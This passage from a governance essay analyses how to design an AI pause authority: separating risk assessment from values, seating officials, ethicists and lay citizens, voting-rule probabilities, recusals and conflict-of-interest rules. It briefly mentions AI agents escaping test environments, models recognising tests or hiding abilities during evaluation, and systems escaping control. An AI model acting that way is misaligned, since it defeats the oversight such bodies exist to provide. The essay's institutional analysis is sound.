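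### Can facts and values be separated?

The US National Research Council made the distinction between risk assessment and risk management standard in its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, written for agencies that regulate toxic substances. Risk assessment uses scientific evidence to describe the harm an exposure may do. The Council divided it into four steps: identify the hazard, relate the dose to the effect, estimate people's exposure, and combine the results into a description of the risk. Risk management is deciding what to do about the risk, taking into account costs, law, politics and which risks are acceptable. The Council wanted agencies to keep the two apart in their reasoning, so that nobody could pass off a policy preference as a scientific finding, but it advised against giving them to separate organisations.

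Critics object that value judgements are already part of the assessment. The Council itself counted about 50 points where an assessor may have to choose between scientifically plausible assumptions. The philosopher Richard Rudner had argued more generally in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

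In the safety case with 1,000 trial runs and no breakout, the upper limit on the true breakout rate is 0.07% at 50% confidence, 0.3% at 95% and 0.46% at 99%. Over a year's 100,000 runs, that means up to 70, 300 or 460 breakouts. Statistics can't determine which figure belongs in the summary, so whoever picks one partly decides how cautious the pause authority will be.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. The technical staff could do so here by giving all three figures. But before there is any probability to report, someone has to decide which trials count, and whether they are worthless because the model might have recognised the test. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes similar judgements in dioxin research, where successive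 groups of pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about the tumours.

The Council's remedy was to agree on default assumptions in advance and publish them. A second report, *Understanding Risk* (1996), recommended involving affected people from the start, when analysts decide what to study. The objection therefore counts against a strict division of labour, in which experts estimate and others decide, but it strengthens the case for non-technical members. If value judgements appear throughout the evidence, those members have to be present when the technical members argue about it. They can ask why the summary uses 95% without knowing machine learning.

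### Officials

A halt order has little effect unless someone can inspect a data centre or take a company to court, and officials already have such powers. The government used existing export controls to stop Anthropic's two models in June 2026, so it did not have to create a new power first. Officials also see secret intelligence, for example on whether a foreign state has stolen a model or how close a rival is to building one. They may also see new models early. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

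Against this, officials take instructions, and the government that instructs them may want to win a race. A lost lead is a cost of every halt, including a justified one. If *L* is that cost, halting is the better choice only when

*p* > (*N* + *L*) / (*M* + *N*).

If *M* is 99 and *N* is 1, an official who puts the lost lead at 9 on the same scale will support a halt only when the probability of harm exceeds 10%, rather than 1%. Concern about the lead may be legitimate, since a less careful rival could overtake the halted developer. But a member under instructions cannot change the weight given to that concern after hearing the evidence.

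Officials lead the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. National intelligence director Jay Clayton heads it, and the other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor all have law degrees, and their biographies in Mint mention no career in AI research.

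Trump told the task force to keep America in the lead and to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, says the task force will examine existing statutes, possible steps for Congress, and how companies report breaches. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. The members are officials and had to get technical judgement elsewhere, so at the same meeting they commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models from the President's Council of Advisors on Science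 and Technology.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force cannot issue a halt order. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not state its powers when he announced it. Its members have powers through their other posts. Stan reports that Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the Justice Department's own task force, which is meant to organise AI enforcement and serve as a contact point. Companies therefore have reason to listen to Trump's force, although no procedure governs what it may ask of them.

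Clayton said in September that no American should think pausing AI development is a good strategy, because other countries are continuing to develop it, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He was rejecting a general pause and might still support an order against one dangerous model, as his government did in June. But in terms of the halting rule, he has publicly put a high value on *L*.

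A pause authority needs officials to share intelligence and enforce its orders, but they can do both without a vote. If officials do get votes, the best candidates work for agencies that would have to deal with a disaster, such as those responsible for public health or the electricity grid. These agencies have more to lose if the authority fails to order a necessary halt than agencies whose job is to stay ahead of China.

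### Ethicists

Clinical trials offer a working model of a mixed committee that considers when to stop. During a trial, a data monitoring committee reviews results that the doctors and patients cannot see, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor, often a drug company, makes the decision. The committee can err by stopping too late, which leaves patients on a harmful treatment, or too early, which may deprive future patients of a useful one.

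In its 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration says that a clinical trial's data monitoring committee usually includes clinicians from the relevant specialties and at least one biostatistician. For trials with unusually high risks or broad implications for public health, it suggests that the committee may include a medical ethicist who knows how trials work. Some committees also have a member who brings the patients' point of view. Frontier AI would easily qualify as high-risk, and an ethicist on a body that can halt it should likewise understand the technical evidence, because one who cannot follow an evaluation will miss the value judgements in it.

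The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, shows how a decision to stop can involve value judgements. In 2002 its monitoring board recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women after an average of 5.2 years. Breast cancers had passed a limit set in advance, and a "global index" of heart disease, stroke, blood clots, several cancers, hip fractures and death pointed to overall harm. The index counted whichever event came first for each woman, so a hip fracture could weigh as much as a stroke. An ethicist's role is to notice such choices and ask whether they are defensible. On a pause authority, an ethicist would also ask who bears the risk without having agreed to it, and would help the members write down reasons that outsiders can examine.

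There seems to be no controlled comparison of monitoring committees with and without ethicists, and such committees deliberate in private. Better evidence comes from hospitals, where ethicists advise on disputed treatment. In a trial of 551 intensive-care patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values, Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) offered ethics consultations to a randomly chosen group. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there, but overall mortality did not differ. Andereck and colleagues (2014) brought ethicists in early at a single hospital, whether or not there was a dispute, and found no significant effect. Ethicists can apparently change decisions when people already disagree about values, and they had no vote in either trial.

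There is less evidence that ethicists' own verdicts are better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers about as much as they swayed other educated people. Ethicists also disagree deeply about the size of *M*. An ethicist who counts all the people who might ever live will regard extinction as vastly worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, and will want to halt development even when the probability of extinction is tiny. Whoever chooses the ethicist can therefore choose the threshold for a halt. A pause authority would get most of the benefit without this danger by having an ethicist on its staff with the right to address all the members.

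### Three ways to seat the public

Delegates from interest groups, such as trade unions, consumer organisations or churches, know their members' concerns and have staff to help them prepare, but their organisations expect them to defend a set position. Many people with a stake have no organisation to represent them, such as future patients who might benefit from a drug that a halted system would have helped to find. Interest groups can make their case as witnesses, and a vote would mainly give them a reason to bargain.

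A government can also appoint lay members to serve as individuals. US rules on research with human subjects require every institutional review board, the committee that approves such studies, to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. With few exceptions, the board can approve a study at a meeting only if such a member attends, and it can suspend a study already under way. In the United Kingdom, the chair of the authority that licenses embryo research cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher. Lay people already vote, then, on whether research may go ahead. Some lay members of review boards have told interviewers that they felt outnumbered or intimidated by the scientists, so a single lay seat may achieve little. Appointed members may also resemble the people who chose them more than they resemble the public.

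Sortition, the choice of citizens by lot, avoids that problem. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, from a pool of submissions. A developer would have to adopt one of the three to win certain federal contracts. CAISI would analyse the submissions but not choose among them. A pause authority could similarly let citizens choose among worked-out options for risk thresholds.

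The public may not want citizens to decide alone. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues for a stronger public voice but cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts on AI guardrails more than the federal government or the industry.

### The Cambridge citizen board of 1976

The nearest precedent for lay people judging a halt to research comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory there for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. The laboratory would operate at containment level P3, the second strictest of four. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. After heated public hearings, the city council called on 7 July for a three-month moratorium, later extended, on work at the two strictest levels. It also asked for a citizen board to advise on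 whether the research might harm public health.

The city manager chose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil and chaired the board, a structural engineer, a physician, a nun from a local hospital and a community activist. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic who later wrote a history of the controversy, also served. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. They spent about 100 hours over four months hearing scientists from both sides and visiting laboratories. They also held a debate modeled on a trial, with themselves as the jury.

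In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the new federal guidelines, with further precautions. Laboratories would have to train staff, check the organisms they used and monitor whether any survived in workers' bodies. A city committee would supervise the work. The board wrote that research could not justify a public risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". On 7 February, after a seven-month moratorium, the council passed an ordinance that followed the board's main advice and banned work at the strictest level, P4.

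Few people now think the research was as dangerous as its critics feared, so the moratorium was probably unnecessary, though it was short and affected only a few laboratories. It did not drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became a centre of biotechnology. The board's decision looks good in hindsight, and its members found practical gaps in guidelines that specialists had written. But the members were hand-picked, some had medical or academic training, and no foreign rival was waiting to overtake Harvard.

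The order of events matters for a pause authority. Elected councillors imposed the halt quickly, and the citizens then took months to decide, in effect, whether work could resume. The universities also had good reason to answer the board's questions, because the work could not restart until the board had finished.

### Citizens' panels on AI

Several groups have since asked ordinary people to deliberate about AI, though not about a halt. In 2019 British researchers convened two citizens' juries of 18 people each for five days to decide whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than its ability to explain itself. The jurors preferred accuracy in two medical cases, diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but valued an explanation at least as much in hiring and criminal justice. They could evidently weigh one consideration against another and adjust the balance when the stakes changed,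 which is the kind of judgement that setting *M* against *N* requires.

Larger exercises have been shorter and broader. In 2023 Stanford University and Meta ran a deliberative poll, which surveys a representative sample before and after discussion, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A majority in each country accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta, which builds such chatbots, commissioned the poll. The European Commission recently convened a panel of around 150 randomly selected citizens on democratic resilience, with AI as one of many topics. The panel made 23 recommendations after three sessions in three months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission promised only that the recommendations would inform its work.

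Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf as a substitute for such meetings. Most of the 746 participants would rather have taken part themselves. But the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, between giving one's views to a single AI model and participating directly.

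These exercises show that people chosen from the public can discuss AI sensibly and reach conclusions. None gave participants a disputed safety case, secret evidence or a deadline of a few days.

### Incompetence, slowness and secrecy

Most lay members will know too little at the start, as their opponents say, but deliberation can change what people think. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes a 2019 meeting at which 523 Americans discussed policy using balanced briefings and competing experts. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to leave fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% once participants had considered its cost. Shifts this large show that people were listening, but also that whoever writes the briefing has a lot of power. A pause authority should therefore let both the developer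 under review and its critics challenge the briefing before the members see it.

The objection is harder to answer when the technical members disagree about the facts, because lay members may then cast the deciding votes on a question they understand least. The authority can reduce this danger by recording the technical members' estimates separately and having lay members normally start from the median. Suppose five technical members put the probability of serious harm at 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 20%. A lay member would take 5% and compare it with the highest acceptable risk. This lets lay members concentrate on whether the risk is acceptable, though they should be free to depart from the median if they explain why.

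Citizens chosen by lot cannot meet, learn and decide within the first days of an emergency; the processes in Cambridge and Brussels took months. These citizens are better suited to decisions that can wait, such as the threshold for future halts or the terms on which a long halt should end. Lay members with a fixed term can train beforehand and join a call at an hour's notice, like any other member.

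The need for secrecy also favours a few appointed lay members, because the government can vet them and give them access to classified evidence and trade secrets. Doing this for 100 citizens would be slow, and a leak would be more likely. Prabhu suggests that AI agents could represent people where corporations and governments cannot readily share information. That would be strange for a pause authority, since the agents might run on a model from a developer under review. In the experiments, agents also gained influence when they were instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative.

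Much of the evidence a pause authority hears may not need to be secret. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise the nine private forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer organised in 2023, which gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators and left no comprehensive public record. They think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills, although Schumer blamed the Republicans and nobody can test either claim. Their stronger example is the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings even though it dealt with national security. A pause authority could hear general evidence in public and close only the sessions that deal with a model's weaknesses or with classified intelligence.

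### A vote or a separate panel

An advisory panel is easier to create than a voting seat, but its influence depends on whoever receives the advice. The Cambridge board had only advisory power, and the council largely followed its advice. The councillors had asked for help with a decision they did not want to make alone, and they could not easily have ended the moratorium without it. France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate, with 150 members chosen by lot, had less influence. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on its proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. A pause authority under pressure from companies and governments may be more like the French government, free to disregard its panel's advice.

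Appointed lay members should vote alongside the technical members on halting and resuming development, because they can see the confidential evidence, act quickly and make the others explain themselves. A larger panel chosen by lot should set the acceptable level of risk every few years, from options the technical staff have worked out. The panel's choice needs some legal force. For example, the law could require members who depart from it to publish their reasons, and let a court check whether they have done so.

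## How many seats, in what balance, and with what majority

What a pause authority does depends on its voting rule as well as its members. The same seven people will miss many dangerous training runs under one rule and stop many safe ones under another.

### One body under different voting rules

Suppose seven members vote on whether to halt a training run. Each votes for a halt with probability 0.7 if the run needs one and 0.3 if it does not, and no member's vote depends on another's. When *n* members vote and each favours a halt with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* votes for it:

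P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part in square brackets is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. If the run needs a halt, the chance of exactly four votes is 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or 22.7%. The chances of five, six and seven votes are 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%. These four chances add up to 87.4%, so a body that requires four votes misses 12.6% of the halts it should order.

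| Votes required for a halt | Missed halts (share of dangerous runs) | Needless halts (share of safe runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 35.3% | 2.9% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 0.02% |

The best rule depends on how bad a missed halt is compared with a needless one. Suppose one run in ten needs a halt, so the odds before the vote are 1 to 9. Each vote for a halt multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. If four of the seven members vote for a halt, the probability that the run needs one is about 21%. With three votes it is 4.5%, and with two it is 0.9%. An authority that considers a missed halt nine times as bad as a needless one should halt when this probability is above 10%, so it should require four votes. If its threshold is 1%, three votes are enough.

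This reasoning assumes that members vote on whether the run is dangerous. A member who votes for a halt whenever the risk exceeds 1% has already allowed for the great harm a missed halt could do, and a low voting threshold would allow for it twice. The law should therefore specify whether members are judging if the run is dangerous or deciding if it should be halted.

Rosenbacke and colleagues present the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" halts the launch, as a model for stopping AI systems. In the example, that rule would stop 91.8% of safe runs. The rule works for rockets because each controller is responsible for a different system and the team can usually try again soon. Members of a pause authority would all answer the same question, and a halt might last for months.

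### More seats or better members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided members judge independently and are each right more often than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem and its later variants. If independent members are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three members, 83.7% with five, 87.4% with seven and 90.1% with nine. Each extra pair of seats improves accuracy by less than the pair before, but the authority still has to find two more qualified people and reach them in an emergency.

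Better members can improve a body's decisions more than additional ones, a trade-off that *More, better or different?* (2024) examines mathematically. Five members who are each right 75% of the time reach the correct decision in 89.6% of cases, which beats seven members who are each right 70% of the time. If one of those seven knows so little that their vote amounts to a coin toss, the body's accuracy falls to 83.7%, the same as if it had only five members, each right 70% of the time.

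### Members who make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose three of the seven members always vote together. If the three favour a halt, they need only one of the other four to join them, but if they oppose it, all four others must vote for it. The chance that a needed halt gets four votes becomes

0.7 × (1 − 0.3⁴) + 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 76.6%,

down from 87.4%. Three independent members would do slightly better, at 78.4%. If four of the seven always vote together, the other three might as well stay at home, and the body is no more accurate than one person.

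Three members may in effect contribute only one independent opinion, even if they do not collude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes are correlated whenever people share evidence, concepts or methods, even if they never meet and their votes are secret. Three researchers who learned to evaluate models in the same programme may all overlook the same flaw in a test. Three former colleagues may all trust a measurement because their old company relied on it. Three members who depend on one foundation for grants may all be reluctant to question the research it favours.

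A majority can also become more accurate when members tend to make different mistakes. Krishna Ladha showed this in a 1992 extension of Condorcet's theorem, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains. Suppose three members are each wrong 30% of the time. The majority is right in 70% of cases if they are always wrong together, and in every case if no two of them are ever wrong at once. Real members' errors will never divide so neatly, but the example shows why a nuclear safety engineer may add more to a panel of machine-learning researchers than another equally good machine-learning researcher.

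Even in a well-mixed body, members share one source of error because they all read the same safety case. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches but cannot exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the safety case supports the right decision in 90% of cases, and each of seven members reads it correctly 70% of the time. The majority is then right about 80% of the time, and adding members cannot bring it above 90%. Technical staff who run their own tests could raise that limit, so a pause authority that can afford either two more members or a second team of testers may do better with the testers.

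The voting record offers a rough check on independence. Seven independent members of the assumed accuracy would all agree in only about 8% of votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Talmudic rule that a court voting unanimously to convict had to acquit, because nobody had found anything to say for the accused. A pause authority need not overturn its unanimous decisions, but if its members agree nearly every time, either the cases are easy or the members are repeating one another, and an outside review could find out which.

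### Recusals, quorums and alternates

When an order covers several developers, several members may have to step aside from the same vote. The effect depends on whether the law requires a fixed number of votes or a majority of those taking part.

| Members recused | Chance that a needed halt passes with four votes required | Chance with a majority of those voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 87.4% (four of seven) |
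| One | 74.4% | 74.4% (four of six) |
| Two | 52.8% | 83.7% (three of five) |
| Three | 24.0% | 65.2% (three of four) |

If a halt always requires four votes, a recusal has the same effect as a vote against it. After three recusals, the four remaining members must all agree, which happens 24.0% of the time (0.7⁴) if each independently has a 70% chance of voting to halt. Requiring a majority of those voting instead avoids most of this problem. This rule works better with five voters than with six, because six can tie.

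Recusals can leave a body with too few members to decide a case, as happened to the US Supreme Court in 2008. Four of its nine justices stepped aside from *American Isuzu Motors v. Ntsebeza*, a suit by victims of apartheid against dozens of companies, apparently because of shareholdings in some of the companies and a family tie. The court needs six justices to decide a case and has no substitutes, so the lower court's ruling stood, even though the companies had asked for the review. A developer could deliberately cause recusals, for example by offering research contracts to the institutions where members work.

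A quorum, the minimum number who must take part, prevents a handful of members from acting for everyone, but it can also let a minority block a decision by staying away. FINRA's *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote* requires a majority of the board to attend, including at least half of the public governors, who must have no material business relationship with the brokerage industry. A majority of those present then decides. Governors may attend by phone but may not vote by proxy. On a board of 22, the quorum is 12, and if only 12 attend, seven votes are enough, so less than a third of the board could act for all of it. A pause authority could accept this for a short halt that the full body can soon review, but letting so few members restart dangerous work would be much harder to defend.

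Alternates reduce the need to choose between these risks. US federal courts may seat up to six alternate jurors in a criminal trial. The alternates must have the same qualifications as other jurors, go through the same selection and hear the same evidence, and they step in when a juror cannot continue. A pause authority could appoint alternates in advance for each kind of member, give them the same clearances and papers, and fix the order in which it calls them, so that the chair cannot determine the result by choosing a substitute after learning what the vote is about. In the example, three alternates as accurate as the members they replace would bring the chance of a needed halt back to 87.4%. A technical member's alternate should also be technical, since recusals will tend to remove the people who know the companies best.

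### What the voting model leaves out

Nobody knows how accurate the members would be, so the figure of 0.7 is an assumption. An authority could not easily measure its members' actual accuracy, because it would rarely learn whether a run it halted was dangerous. Members may also be better at recognising danger than safety, in which case the two error rates would no longer be symmetric.

Members' accuracy will also vary from case to case. A model that hides its abilities during tests may mislead most of the people who read the results. If each member is right only 40% of the time in such cases, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time. Condorcet's result reverses when members are usually wrong, so adding seats makes a mistake more likely.

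Members also talk to each other before they vote. Discussion can correct an error, as when a security specialist explains a log that the others misread, or it can spread the error of whoever speaks most confidently. The model cannot predict which will happen more often. If members use the Delphi method, the authority can at least compare their first and revised ratings to learn how much they influence each other. The percentages can help compare voting rules, but not forecast how often a real body would be wrong.

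### Different majorities for halting and resuming

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the expert board of a government AI project might decide reversible matters, such as approving a new way of testing models, by simple majority, but require a supermajority for decisions that may be irreversible, such as resuming training after a pause. The members can lift a halt that proves needless, though they cannot recover the lost time. But if a resumed training run produces a system that escapes control, they cannot undo that with a later vote.

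If resuming work in the example takes five votes out of seven, members let dangerous work restart in only 2.9% of cases but keep safe work stopped in 35.3%. Requiring five votes to order a halt has the opposite effect, and members miss 35.3% of the halts that are needed. A supermajority rule favors the outcome that applies when the vote fails, so anyone who proposes "a supermajority for serious decisions" should say which decision they mean.

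A higher bar for resuming has drawbacks. Four members may come to believe the work is safe and still be unable to restart it, although the same four would never have voted to stop it. Members who foresee this may hesitate to order a halt, which would cause some of the missed halts the rule is meant to prevent. Repeated votes also weaken the protection. If a developer with an unsafe system applied every month and the members judged it afresh each time, the chance of at least one wrong approval within a year would be about 30%. Real members would remember their last decision, so the true figure should be lower, but the authority should still require new evidence before voting again.

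The decision to halt is easier when the first halt is short. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the project's technical staff could stop a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could use this power for sabotage. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend.

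A seven-member pause authority could combine these ideas:

- Any two members can start a halt of 72 hours, once for each new piece of evidence.
- Four votes extend it; otherwise it expires.
- Five votes are needed to end an extended halt, and the members must vote at least every 60 days if the developer has submitted new evidence.

In the example, at least two members would favour a halt in 99.6% of the cases that need one and in 67.1% of those that do not. These halts would last three days. If each lasted a year, so many needless ones would be intolerable. Repeated short halts could still do real damage, so the first rule ties each one to new evidence.

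### What happens when the members deadlock

A six-member body will split three to three in 18.5% of votes, and the legal rule for ties will decide those cases. If work continues unless a majority votes to stop it, the body will miss 25.6% of needed halts and stop work in 7.0% of cases where no halt is needed. If work stops unless a majority approves it, the two rates are reversed, even though the members and their opinions are the same.

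At the US Federal Election Commission, inaction favours the people under scrutiny. The commission has six seats, with no more than three for any one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so a 3–3 split blocks one. For most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, it had too few members to hold such a vote. If a pause authority worked this way, a government that disliked halts could disable it without changing the law, by leaving seats empty.

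A rule that work stops unless the members approve it removes that temptation but creates another, because opponents of a project could win by delay. A vacancy would also hurt the developer. Errors accumulate when a project needs several approvals. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before the main stage of training, after it, before internal use of the model, and whenever the model receives new permissions, with a supermajority required at each. If five of seven members had to approve at four checkpoints and judged independently each time, a safe model would pass all four only 17.5% of the time. The real chance would be higher, since members who had approved a model once would probably do so again, but the number of approvals still matters as much as the majority required for each.

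The law can use both defaults. Training a system well beyond anything tested so far could require approval, since failing to halt would do the most harm there, while work on systems with known abilities could continue unless the members stopped it. To prevent ties, an alternate could bring the number of voters back to seven. This would be better than giving the chair a second vote, as many committees do, because on a pause authority that would make the choice of chair decisive in the closest cases. If a tie still occurs, the members should have to state which fact they disagree about, so that the technical staff can test it before the next vote.

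### Two existing seat plans

Rosenbacke and colleagues have drawn up a seat plan for a body that would judge whether AI companies have given adequate answers about who can stop their systems. It would have five to seven members, including one each from:

- AI safety research
- public health, or another field with long experience of accountability
- institutional investment
- law or supervision
- a sector that uses AI

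No laboratory or fund that the body judges would get a seat. Members would serve three-year terms and choose their own chair. The body could publish its judgements but could not stop anything or inspect a model.

These five people would probably make different mistakes, which is a strength, although the investor and the member from an AI-using sector might both place a high value on keeping systems available. But only one of the five seats requires knowledge of AI safety, which is a weakness for a pause authority because diversity cannot make up for low accuracy. If five independent members each read a safety case correctly 60% of the time, their majority is right in 68.3% of cases, so one member who is right 70% of the time would do better alone. The plan suits a body that reads companies' accounts of their own governance, but a body that judges technical evidence needs more technical members.

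In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). FINRA's board shows how hard it is to preserve a balance between insiders and outsiders. Its *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. In 2017 the board had 13 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. By September 2024 it had 12 public governors, and FINRA now lists 11, while the industry still has ten. Public governors have remained the larger group throughout, and FINRA's first board, in 2007, also had 11 of them.

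The loss of two public seats nevertheless changed who can win a vote. The public governors could pass a measure on their own when they held 13 of 24 seats, but with 11 of 22 they tie if everyone else opposes them. If one public governor sides with the industry members and the chief executive, they have a majority. A rule that one group must outnumber another does not guarantee it a majority of the whole board.

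Critics also question whether FINRA's public governors are independent of the industry. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull a board away from the public's priorities. *FINRA Governance Review*, a 2017 report by Stoltmann and Edwards for an association of lawyers who represent investors, found that public governors often arrived after long careers at Wall Street firms. William Heyman, the board's chairman at the time, had first joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor, then became a public governor in 2006 while working for the same insurance company. FINRA's spokeswoman replied that every governor must be unbiased and vote for the good of investors, industry and the market, according to Financial Advisor.

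The critics' evidence is limited because the association's members bring claims against brokers, which gives them an interest in a stricter FINRA, and because the report describes governors' careers rather than how they voted. The current public governors include former executives of Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Piper Sandler, but also two former division directors of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a former head of Ontario's securities regulator. However, a person can satisfy FINRA's ban on material business relationships but still see most questions as the industry does. In the voting example, one or two such members could turn a bloc of three into a majority.

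A pause authority could guard against this by matching its voting rule to the balance of its seats. If it had four technical and three lay members, and needed four votes to halt work and five to resume it, the technical members could order a halt on their own but would need at least one lay vote to resume. A single lay member who had come to favour the developers could cast that vote, so the law should require at least two of the three lay members to agree before dangerous work restarts.

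## Rules on financial and professional ties

Balancing the seats carefully does little good if some members stand to gain or lose money from the vote. This problem will be common on a pause authority because many people who understand frontier systems have worked for a developer, advised one, or depended on donors who also invest in one. The law has to specify which of these ties matter and what a member must do about each.

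### The ties that matter

Developers give staff much of their pay in shares or options, and former employees often keep them for years. When the share price changes, the value of an option changes by a larger percentage. If a share is worth $100 and an option lets its holder buy one for $60, exercising the option brings a gain of $40. If the share price falls 20%, to $80, the gain halves to $20.

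Shares in suppliers create a similar interest, because a long halt would reduce demand for chips and cloud computing. Some suppliers also own stakes in developers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic and Microsoft does in OpenAI.

Consulting fees and research grants usually involve less money, but the recipient may hope for more. Researchers may also receive free computing credits from a developer and forget to count them. Several acceptable roles can together create a problem. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how Yoshua Bengio chaired a report for the British government, joined the advisory board of a research programme and leads a project that the programme funds. In April 2025, the government also gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Kahl argues that each role may follow its own rules while nobody checks how the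 roles fit together. A pause authority should keep one register of all its members' roles and income.

Donors and family can tie a member to several organisations at once. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. By 2021 the Amodeis had co-founded Anthropic and Moskovitz had invested in it. Karnofsky's existing relationships now tied him to a second AI company. Because ties can change in this way, members need to update their declarations whenever their circumstances change.

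Financial ties can also bias a member towards a halt. A member whose institute relies on a donor that campaigns for a pause may fear that voting to let work resume would lose the institute its next grant. That dependence is a financial tie, whatever the member believes about AI, and the same rules should apply to it.

The prospect of a job at an AI developer may influence a member who has no financial stake in one. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors. He brought a confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee later leaked a newer list while seeking a job at KPMG, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A member of a pause authority would know which developer might have to stop next, which is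 even more valuable information.

### Four remedies

A pause authority can respond to a tie in four ways, from the mildest to the most severe:

- **Disclosure.** The member declares the tie and keeps the vote. This is enough if the tie has ended or is trivial, such as a single lecture fee from several years ago.
- **Recusal.** The member sits out one decision. This suits a tie that affects only that decision, for example if a close friend ran the evaluation under review.
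- **Divestment.** The member sells a holding. This is necessary if a halt could noticeably change its value, and it works only if the member is free to sell.
- **Exclusion.** The person cannot serve. This is for ties that nobody can remove before the term starts, such as a current job at a developer, shares that cannot be sold, or a spouse in a developer's senior management.

Disclosing a conflict of interest protects against bias less than it appears to. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high, and they exaggerated more when the guessers knew about this incentive. The guessers did not correct enough for the exaggeration. Assessing a safety case is very different from valuing a jar of coins,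 but members of the body may likewise underestimate how far a declared interest has shaped a colleague's argument.

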